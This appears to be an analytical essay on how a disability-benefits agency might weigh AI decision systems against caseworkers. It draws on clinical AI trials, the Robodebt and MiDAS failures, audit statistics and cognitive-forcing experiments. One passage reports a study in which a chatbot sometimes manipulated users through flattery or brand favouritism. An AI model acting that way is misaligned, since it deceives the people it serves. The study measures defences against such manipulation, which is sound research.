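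Mammography suits this sort of comparison unusually well because the task is narrow and it usually becomes clear within two years who had cancer. With a disability claim, it may never become clear whether the decision was right.

### Language models in the clinic

Field studies of language models look at work closer to a benefits caseworker's, because the staff rely on notes, conversation and a good deal of judgment. The results of these studies are also less encouraging.

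Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

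A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues again found better records among officers with the tool, who had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

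Patients did not clearly do better, however. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably disagree because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic had 329 patients with AI and 24 without. With so few failures, a modest benefit is very hard to detect. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients.

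A Nigerian study suggests another reason better records may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback, and revise the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. Because of a software error, the ratings cover only 491 patients. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

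The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were mixed, because the feedback prevented some needless malaria tests but led to needless tests for the other two conditions.

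If the benefits agency's auditors count errors only by rereading the file, they may prefer the system's decision because it fits the file well. A better audit would contact the claimant and her doctor for at least some claims, since the facts that would overturn the decision may not be in the file.

Less evidence comes from benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. Answering a question about the rules is easier than deciding a claim, so the trial supports only a narrow use of AI.

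### Worse together than the better one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency that can't decide between staff and a system may therefore get worse decisions by using both than by using the better one.

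Adding AI tended to help people when they outperformed it, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. MIT Sloan also lists creating content among the tasks where combinations of people and AI do well. The combinations did worse at choosing between options, which is what a caseworker does.

On these results, people using AI can still do better than people working alone. In the benefits office, caseworkers who see the system's recommendation might get 6.5% of claims wrong. That would be 650 errors a month, 150 fewer than staff make alone and 150 more than the system makes alone. Keeping a caseworker involved would then give up half of the gain from using the system alone, so an agency that insists on it should have another reason, such as wanting someone to explain the decision.

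Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has since become better than people at more tasks, which could make the unhelpful case more common, but people may also have become better at using it.

Later results mostly fit the pattern. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 72%. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's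 plan.

MASAI is an exception, because people and AI together detected more cancers than people alone, with less work. One plausible explanation is that the AI had a fixed job. It determined how many radiologists would look at each mammogram, and nobody had to decide each time whether that was good advice.

The gain also depends on whether staff have to ask for the system's help. Penda's earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician asked for it, and Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. If caseworkers sent a random 60% of claims to the benefits system and decided the rest themselves, the office would avoid 180 errors a month instead of 300. They would avoid more if they could tell which claims the system handles well.

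### Three failures that ran for years

The figures so far describe systems that worked roughly as intended. Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair show what can happen when a system doesn't, or when its owners' intentions were the problem.

Robodebt searched for welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then was out of work and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights and hid it. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

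The scheme began in 2015. From 2017, a tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging alone, but the government kept relying on that method until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from roughly 433,000 people. An error rate hardly makes sense here, because the method had no legal basis even when the sum was correct.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and for almost two years it let the system issue fraud findings that no person had checked. The agency could then demand that claimants repay their benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. When it later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings, it found 93% were wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues legal disputes over automated decisions, lists the sum in the claimants' case against the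 agency as $20 million.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often in full and over small paperwork mistakes. A risk model helped select applications for checking, and it counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Software was only part of the cause, because officials examined the selected files and interpreted the law very harshly. The national ombudsman criticised the handling of one group of cases in 2017, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. There is no single error rate to compare with Michigan's.

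In all three countries, people deliberately chose to automate. Australian ministers approved Robodebt as a budget measure, even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging would need a change in the law. Michigan chose to buy MiDAS, but it is much less clear that anyone compared its fraud findings with those of investigators before letting it act on them. The Dutch authority wanted to be tough on fraud and chose its tools accordingly.

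So a rule that only required somebody to choose would probably have stopped none of these systems. A test on a few hundred real cases might have stopped MiDAS, since a 93% error rate would show up in almost any sample. Stopping Robodebt would have required someone outside the department to see the legal advice.

The director can't tell from these cases how likely such a failure is. *Beyond Explanation* lists 30 disputes over government benefits, including cases from Idaho, Arkansas and Britain, but a list of disputes leaves out every system that nobody sued over. The three affairs do show how long a failure can last after people have begun to complain.

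### The break-even point

If an error counts the same whether the agency causes it by acting or by waiting, the harm from waiting is 300 extra errors a month at the benefits office, or 3,600 a year.

Now suppose the supplier sends out a faulty update that adds 2,000 errors a month to the system's usual 500. If the agency takes six months to notice and undo it, the update causes 12,000 extra errors. If the chance of such a fault in any year is p, the expected number of extra errors is 12,000 × p a year. This is less than the 3,600 errors the system prevents each year, so using it still reduces errors overall, as long as p is below 30%.

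A 30% yearly chance is roughly one such fault every three years. Many people would guess that the real risk is lower, at least with a competent supplier, in which case the agency should use the system. But the answer depends heavily on how fast the agency reacts:

| Time until the agency stops the fault | Errors the fault adds | Use still pays if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,000 | 100% (even one fault every year is worth it) |
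| 3 months | 6,000 | 60% |
| 6 months | 12,000 | 30% |
| 12 months | 24,000 | 15% |
| 22 months, about as long as MiDAS ran unchecked | 44,000 | 8% |

If the agency halves the time it takes to detect a fault, it can accept twice the risk. Faster detection is probably a cheaper way to make the system worth using than buying a more accurate one. The fault in the example would also be easy to notice, because it would raise the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 25%. Someone who checked 200 random decisions a month would find about 50 errors instead of the usual 10 or so.

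Several things could move the break-even point:

- The fault's errors may do more harm than ordinary ones. If each of them is three times as bad, perhaps because the agency accuses people of fraud and doesn't just refuse them, the limit falls from 30% to 10%.
- Staff can fail on a large scale too. A manager might misread a new regulation and have everyone apply it wrongly for six months. If that has a 5% yearly chance and does as much damage, the system's own risk can go up to 35% before staff become the better choice.
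- The agency might be unable to go back. The calculation assumes that enough assessors remain to take over when the system fails.
- The director may reasonably want to avoid one terrible year even at the price of more errors on average. She would then set her limit below 30%, but she should be able to say how far below, since every year of waiting costs 3,600 errors.

### When the same people lose each time

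The break-even calculation counts errors but doesn't track who suffers them. That is acceptable if each claimant is judged only once, but many people on disability benefit face repeated reviews, and a system that misreads someone's file this year will probably misread it next year.

Suppose 10,000 claimants are each reviewed once a year for three years, and staff get a random 8% wrong each time, while the system always gets the same 5% of claimants wrong.

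| Over three years | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | about 2,210 | 500 |
| People with three wrong decisions | about 5 | 500 |

The system makes 900 fewer errors than the staff and harms far fewer people, but it harms the same 500 people every time. Whether that is better depends on how harm builds up. If three wrong refusals are three times as bad as one, the system is clearly better. But someone might get through one year on savings and lose her home in the third. If two wrong refusals do four times the harm of one, and three do nine times the harm, the staff's errors add up to about 2,800 units of harm and the system's to 4,500.

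Both columns are extremes. Staff also tend to repeat mistakes about the same people, particularly if the new caseworker reads what the last one wrote, and some AI systems are inconsistent. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank households in need of help and found that the same model could produce markedly different rankings when run twice. Such inconsistency would spread the errors across different households, but it would also make a family's place in the queue depend on luck.

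The agency can fix much of the problem while keeping the system by sending anyone the system has refused to a caseworker at the next review. If all 500 errors were wrongful refusals and staff got their usual 8% wrong, only 40 of those people would be wrongly refused again. Staff might do worse if these claims are hard for everyone. The fix fails if the caseworker sees the earlier refusal and copies it, or if the claimant then turns to a private insurer that uses the same supplier's system.

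### How much proof to demand

So far we have assumed the director knows that the system's true error rate is 5%. In reality she has to estimate it, and the standard of proof she sets can favour staff a little or a lot.

Suppose that auditors check 1,000 claims decided by staff and another 1,000 decided by the system. The true improvement is three percentage points, but the audit won't show exactly three, because the auditors might happen to draw an unusually easy or hard batch. The typical size of this random variation, called the standard error, is

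√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points.

A common cautious estimate is the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the improvement measured in the audit minus 1.645 standard errors (about 1.8 points here). A bound calculated this way is above the true improvement only 5% of the time.

One possible rule is to adopt the system if the lower bound is above zero. The audit then has to find an improvement of more than 1.8 points. Since the true improvement is three points, the system is adopted about 86% of the time.

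A stricter director might want to be confident that the system is at least two points better. The lower bound then has to exceed two, so the audit has to show an improvement of more than 3.8 points. The system's true advantage is three points, so it passes only if the sample overstates that advantage by enough, and it fails about 77% of the time.

The rule with a bar of zero has a 14% chance of rejecting this good system, which would otherwise prevent 3,600 errors a year, so it leads to about 500 avoidable errors a year on average. The two-point rule leads to about 2,770. To give the system the same 86% chance of passing under the two-point rule, the agency would have to audit 9,000 claims on each side. The system's true advantage is only one point above that bar instead of three, and measuring a gap a third as large takes nine times as many cases.

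The agency could also reverse the burden of proof and adopt the system unless the audit proves, by the same 95% standard, that staff are better. The table shows how often the agency would adopt a good system, an equal one and a bad one under each rule.

| True error rate of the system (staff: 8%) | Adopt if the bound is above zero | Adopt if the bound is above two points | Adopt unless staff prove better |
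|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 23% | over 99% |
| 8% | 5% | under 1% | 95% |
| 11% | under 1% | under 1% | 26% |

The evidence is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the rule. Requiring the bound to exceed zero seems worth its drawbacks, because it almost certainly keeps a bad system out. The rule in the last column is too lax for benefits claims, because about a quarter of the time it would approve a system that makes 300 more errors a month. The two-point rule adds hardly any protection against bad systems and rejects most good ones.

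The risk of a faulty update is a good reason for the two-point rule to include some margin. Two points are 200 errors a month, or 2,400 a year, which is how many the six-month fault would add in an average year if it had a 20% yearly chance of happening. But that risk only supports comparing the likely improvement with two points, not the rule's further requirement of 95% confidence. If the director adopted the system whenever the audit showed an improvement of more than two points, she would adopt this one about 82% of the time and one that made no difference to the error rate about 5% of the time.

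She can also get a more precise estimate from the same work by having staff and the system decide the same 1,000 claims separately, because an unusually hard or easy sample then affects both alike. Suppose, as before, that out of 10,000 claims, only staff would get 450 wrong, only the system would get 150 wrong, and both would get 350 wrong. The standard error falls to about 0.8 points. She would then adopt the system about 99% of the time under the rule with a bar of zero, but would still reject it 63% of the time under the two-point rule.

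The result of the MASAI trial depended on the standard of proof. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening led to a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher than standard screening, and it passed. It would have failed on the same data if the trial had required proof that it lowered the rate. The lenient standard was sensible because the AI also saved almost half of the work of reading scans. That standard would be harder to justify for an AI benefits system that saved no money or time.

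### Evidence with a short life

An audit measures how one version of the software handled the claims people were making at the time, and suppliers keep changing the software. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial system, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an older and a newer version of a model on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. But it did no better on 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, giving its highest score to 89 of them compared with the older version's 90.

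Although the two versions nearly tied, the newer one raised 23 of the interval cancers to the top score and moved 24 others down from it. It also gave the top score to 963 of the women whom radiologists had called back on a false alarm, compared with 774 for the older version. So a hospital can't assume that an update will keep everything the old version got right.

Old evidence can also underestimate AI. Penda chose GPT-4o for its tool partly because stronger models weren't yet available, and a disappointing result with it is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform. A director should therefore set a date for retesting a system, whether they reject or adopt it. The agency should also measure the 8% again if it hires fifty new caseworkers or the law on eligibility changes.

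Very high standards of proof can also take too long to meet. If the agency can audit 500 claims a month on each side, the 9,000 that the two-point rule needs would take a year and a half. The supplier may replace the version under test long before then, and if it does so each time, the agency will never have enough evidence about the current version.

A quicker method is to test each new version before it goes live on a set of claims for which auditors have already established the right answer, much as Larsen and colleagues did with old mammograms. The agency would have to keep the set secret from the supplier and add recent claims to it. Besides comparing overall error rates, it should look at every claim that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If most of those claimants have the same illness, the agency should keep claims involving that illness with staff, even if the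 overall error rate has fallen.

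## Designing the work so that people turn to AI deliberately

A caseworker at the benefits agency can use even a carefully chosen system without thinking. If the system's recommendation is at the top of every file, the quickest way to finish a case is to press "accept".

Designers have tried to slow people down at the moment they decide. Many of their methods are *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that make people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" gets a doctor to consider what else could explain the symptoms.

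### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to decisions that people make with AI. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and swap it for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested what to swap.

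Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version along with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- In "on demand", the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.
- In "update", they decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- In "wait", they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

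The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

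Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people with forcing caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected some of its good advice. The AI was wrong on 3 of the 12 scored questions in each round. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when it was right, people with forcing picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

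The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a button to a wait. Its evidence for the well-known finding that people dislike the designs that work best is weaker than it sounds. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They said they would like to use them slightly less often, but that difference wasn't significant. The remaining evidence is that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this correlation could simply arise because people who trust a system follow its mistakes.

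Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of forcing depended on *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

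### Showing the AI only on request

With this design, a claimant's file opens without a recommendation, and the caseworker clicks if she wants one. Designers hope she will pay more attention to an answer she asked for. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that people can resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their first idea.

The button takes almost no time, but the caseworker has to guess which claims she needs help with. If she has misremembered a rule, the claim will look easy to her. Suppose staff working alone get 8 of every 100 claims wrong, and 5 of those 8 looked easy. If staff ask only about claims that look hard, the system can prevent at most 3 of the errors. Penda's clinicians asked for help in about 60% of visits when their tool worked this way, but that figure doesn't show whether those were the visits in which they needed it.

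Experiments by Shaw and Nave at the University of Pennsylvania give some idea of who turns to AI. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who summarised the results with help from an AI model, people who trusted AI more also used it more and were less likely to override it when it was wrong. People high in need for cognition used it less and overrode it more. Steven Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that people often let AI structure their thoughts, explanations and decisions.

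If caseworkers behave the same way, those who press the button most will be the least able to spot a bad answer. Use of the button therefore tends to depend on the caseworker's temperament, when the agency wanted it to depend on the difficulty of the claim.

Financial incentives raised the share of faulty answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. But with both incentives and feedback, people's accuracy was still 44 percentage points lower when the AI was faulty than when it was accurate, even though they had deliberately asked for its advice.

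### Deciding first

The caseworker can also record her own decision before she sees the system's, then keep or change it. This is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their own towards it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation.

The outcome then depends on how the caseworker handles disagreement with the system. Of the 10,000 claims in the earlier example, staff and the system would both get 350 wrong. Staff would get another 450 wrong that the system would get right, and the system would get another 150 wrong that staff would get right. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", the caseworker and the system would disagree on 600 claims, and the system would be right on 450 of them.

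| What caseworkers do when the system disagrees | Errors a month |
|---|---|
| Never change their answer | 800 |
| Change it in a random third of cases | 700 |
| Change it in a random half of cases | 650 |
| Always change it | 500 |
| Change it only when the system is right | 350 |

People hope that a caseworker and a system will do better together than either alone because of the last row. The Nigerian health workers were closer to the second row, since they followed about a third of their language model's advice, almost at random.

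People may also judge advice by whether it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. This is a problem for deciding first, because advice that matches a person's judgment can't correct it. On the 350 claims that both the caseworker and the system get wrong, the system's agreement would only make her more confident in her mistake.

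Deciding first also takes longer. If a claim takes 45 minutes by hand and 15 with the system's help, a caseworker who properly decides every claim first gets through at most 10 a day instead of 30. She could write down a quick impression after five minutes, but then she may become attached to a hasty answer. The agency might do better to have her decide without ever seeing the system's answer, and to send the 600 claims where the two answers differ to a second caseworker.

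### Making people wait

A delay gives the caseworker time to form her own view before the answer appears, and then to check whether the explanation supports it. A 30-second delay on each of 10,000 claims a month adds up to 83 hours, or about 11 working days, which is much less time than deciding every claim twice would take.

But she might spend the 30 seconds reading email. Someone who sees the same message thirty times a day will probably realise that the delay is deliberate, though participants in a 15-minute experiment may not. An honest version would show her the medical evidence during the wait, along with the reason for the delay.

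*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates friction that makes people reason from friction that only gets in their way, and puts slow systems in the second group. If that is right, a delay alone shouldn't help much. Yet Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between making people wait and the two designs that asked them to do something. The distinction is sensible, but designers can't yet assume they know which kind of friction a particular step adds.

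### Making people write a reason or answer a question

The agency could require a caseworker to type why she agrees with a recommendation before she accepts it. Writing the reason may help her notice that she doesn't have one. But at two minutes each, the explanations would take 333 hours a month, and caseworkers might end up typing "consistent with the medical evidence" thousands of times.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a forced written response in a different setting. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. With no intervention, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning,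 they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other figure.

With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from writing. Still, the clear improvement came from a timely warning that people could read and move past. Because 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulation, the warning seems to have affected their behavior more than their reported awareness of it.

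Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error. One group had to say what the AI was assuming in a step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third answered both questions. The last group only clicked "Proceed".

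People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". When Ghosh and colleagues accounted for differences between people and between tasks in a second analysis, the ranking on accuracy reversed. In this analysis, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were 55% lower for people who answered the assumptions question than for people who clicked "Proceed".

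The paper recommends the assumptions question, but two analyses gave opposite results, so an agency shouldn't adopt it on this evidence. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though the what-if group had accepted the most flawed work. Asking caseworkers which prompt they find useful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

Forcing also failed in a setting much closer to a real consequential decision, judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants. None reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and they were particularly ineffective for participants low in need for cognition.

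### Giving less than a verdict

The system can also leave the conclusion to the caseworker. It might describe what it found, give part of an answer, or ask a question. She then has no verdict to accept, but she has to do more of the work and may not use the system's information.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Participants' decisions stayed unbiased when a biased AI flagged features of the case without making a recommendation.

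This experiment changed what the AI gave people, whereas the psychiatric study tried to make them think harder about a recommendation. Changing the output looks more promising when an agency suspects bias. But people who can ignore biased flags can also ignore correct ones, so an agency that wants the system to correct its staff's mistakes would need to check that flags still do so.

De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that they were less effective than showing the complete solution. Withholding part of the explanation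 to make people think may also have made the AI's answer harder to check.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged reasoning more accurately when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. The benefits system might ask, "Does any letter cover the months from January to June?" and leave the caseworker to check. This works best when she can find the answer in the file.

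*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work which found that people high in need for cognition also gain more from explanations that come without a recommendation. An agency that tests such a design on the caseworkers who most enjoy thinking hard will probably overestimate how well it works for everybody else.

### Making answers easy to check

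Another approach is to make checking an AI's answer easy enough that people do it without being forced. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the likelihood and consequences of a mistake, and when checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they often accept the answer.

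Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The first study used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where tracing the AI's path was much easier than finding one.

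In later studies in the series, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow than when it was a written list of directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when a right answer earned more money, which fits Shaw and Nave's result on incentives. If the agency rewards caseworkers only for the number of claims they close, the easiest strategy for them is to accept everything the AI recommends.

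If the benefits agency's system links its recommendation to the sentence it relied on in a consultant's letter, staff can check the recommendation more easily than they can decide the claim themselves. Checking a page of general reasons might take as long as deciding the claim.

Whenever the AI was wrong in the maze, its highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. With a benefits claim, the system can overlook a letter and make the wrong recommendation even though everything it highlights is accurate. The agency should therefore expect links to help with misread evidence but do little about missing evidence.

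### Leaving AI out of a set share of claims

The agency could withhold the system from a random share of claims, for example 10%. Caseworkers would decide those from start to finish, which would keep them in practice and let the agency return to manual decisions if the system fails. Choosing the claims at random matters because staff who picked their own would probably pick easy ones.

There is some reason to expect skills to fade if people don't turn to AI deliberately. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a study in which people retained what they could learn from an AI only when they actively considered its recommendations. That study was about learning new things, though, so an agency would need its own evidence on whether experienced assessors lose skills they already have.

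Having caseworkers decide some claims without the system, to keep their skills sharp, adds errors and takes time. If they get 8% of claims wrong alone and 6.5% wrong with the system, withholding it from 1,000 claims a month adds 15 errors. If one claim in ten is done alone and takes 45 minutes, while the others take 15, the average is 18 minutes, so a caseworker with 450 minutes can finish 25 claims a day. If her manager leaves the target at 30, she will rush the claims she does alone.

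Keeping the agency's assessors would mean that fifteen people a month get a wrong decision. That may be worth it as insurance, but the agency should leave out claimants for whom a mistake or delay would be especially harmful.

### When less overreliance means more errors

Friction can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In the table's hypothetical example, the system is right on 95 of 100 claims and wrong on 5. People can only approve or refuse each claim, so rejecting a correct recommendation always produces an error.

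| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong, caseworker accepts | 4 | 2 |
| System wrong, caseworker corrects it | 1 | 3 |
| System right, caseworker accepts | 93 | 90 |
| System right, caseworker rejects it | 2 | 5 |
| **Overreliance** (share of wrong advice accepted) | 80% | 40% |
| **Underreliance** (share of right advice rejected) | 2% | 5% |
| **Correct decisions** | 94 | 93 |

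The agency makes one more error than before, even though overreliance has halved. The system is right so often that a small rise in underreliance adds more errors than a large fall in overreliance removes. The change would look like a great success in an experiment that measured only overreliance.

In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of claims, friction reduces errors only if

*e* × (fall in overreliance) > (1 − *e*) × (rise in underreliance).

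When the system is wrong 25% of the time, as in the meal experiment, a 10-point fall in overreliance is worthwhile if underreliance rises by less than 3.3 points. That limit drops to about half a point when the error rate is 5%, and to a tenth of a point when it is 1%. Friction whose benefits and harms roughly cancel out with a mediocre system will therefore do net harm with a good one. Experiments with AI that is wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases can thus make friction look better than it would be in an agency with an accurate system.

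Friction is more likely to help if the agency adds it only where mistakes are common or serious. Suppose the system recommends refusing 40 of the 100 claims and is wrong on 4 of them, and recommends approving the other 60 and is wrong on 1. The director has also decided that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Friction before a refusal is then worthwhile if underreliance rises by less than a third of the fall in overreliance. Before an approval, underreliance would have to rise by less than a 177th of that fall. The agency should therefore probably make caseworkers stop and think before they refuse a claim, but hardly ever before they approve one.

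### After people see the system make a mistake

Underreliance can also grow without any friction, because people may give up on an algorithm once they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Because of this problem, Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants during the main part of their studies whether each answer was right.

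A caseworker who handles 30 claims a day with a system that has a 5% error rate will get seven or eight wrong recommendations a week, and she may notice several of them. Working alone, she would finish about 50 claims a week and get four wrong, an error rate of 8%, but she might hear about a mistake only months later, if the claimant appeals. So the system can easily seem less reliable to her than she is, and if it works only on request, she may stop using it.

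But in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues also reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, though experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. The results may differ because people start out fairly trusting and become wary once they see mistakes.

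Giving people some control might therefore keep them from abandoning a good system, but it can also make them more willing to follow bad advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper about how eye doctors see anchoring, describes an experiment by Solomon on "customisation bias". People who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not the advice was accurate.

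This finding gives reason to doubt that a deliberate choice makes people more careful. Caseworkers who have chosen to switch the system on, or directors who have spent months selecting it, may defend its answers because those answers feel like their own. The experiment concerned customising a system, not choosing whether to use one, so the effect might not carry over. An agency could test this by randomly giving some caseworkers the button and showing others the recommendation automatically, then comparing how often each group accepts recommendations that auditors know to be wrong.

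### Where friction does not belong

A thirty-second delay makes no difference to a disability claim that takes four months, but it could matter a great deal to a patient who has stopped breathing. In such emergencies, people have to decide beforehand whether to use AI. After testing an alarm, a hospital can decide which patients it will sound for, and nurses can practise responding to it, so no one has to type a reason at the bedside.

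Friction also works poorly in jobs with constant interruptions. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. People who face many warnings learn to dismiss them without reading, as can happen with approval prompts in coding tools. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research that found people get used to repeated warnings, but more slowly when the warnings change in appearance. People also disregarded a warning less often if it appeared when they weren't busy with something else.

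In the same research, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made informed decisions two to three times more likely. A rare block before a serious step may work where a constant one wouldn't, which is another reason to reserve friction for refusals.

People disagree about whether anyone should have to put up with friction. Xu and colleagues call friction a "foundational technical prerequisite" for governing AI, and propose having several AI agents openly disagree so that the user has to judge between them. They give psychological reasons to expect this to work and suggest ways to measure it, but they haven't tested the design.

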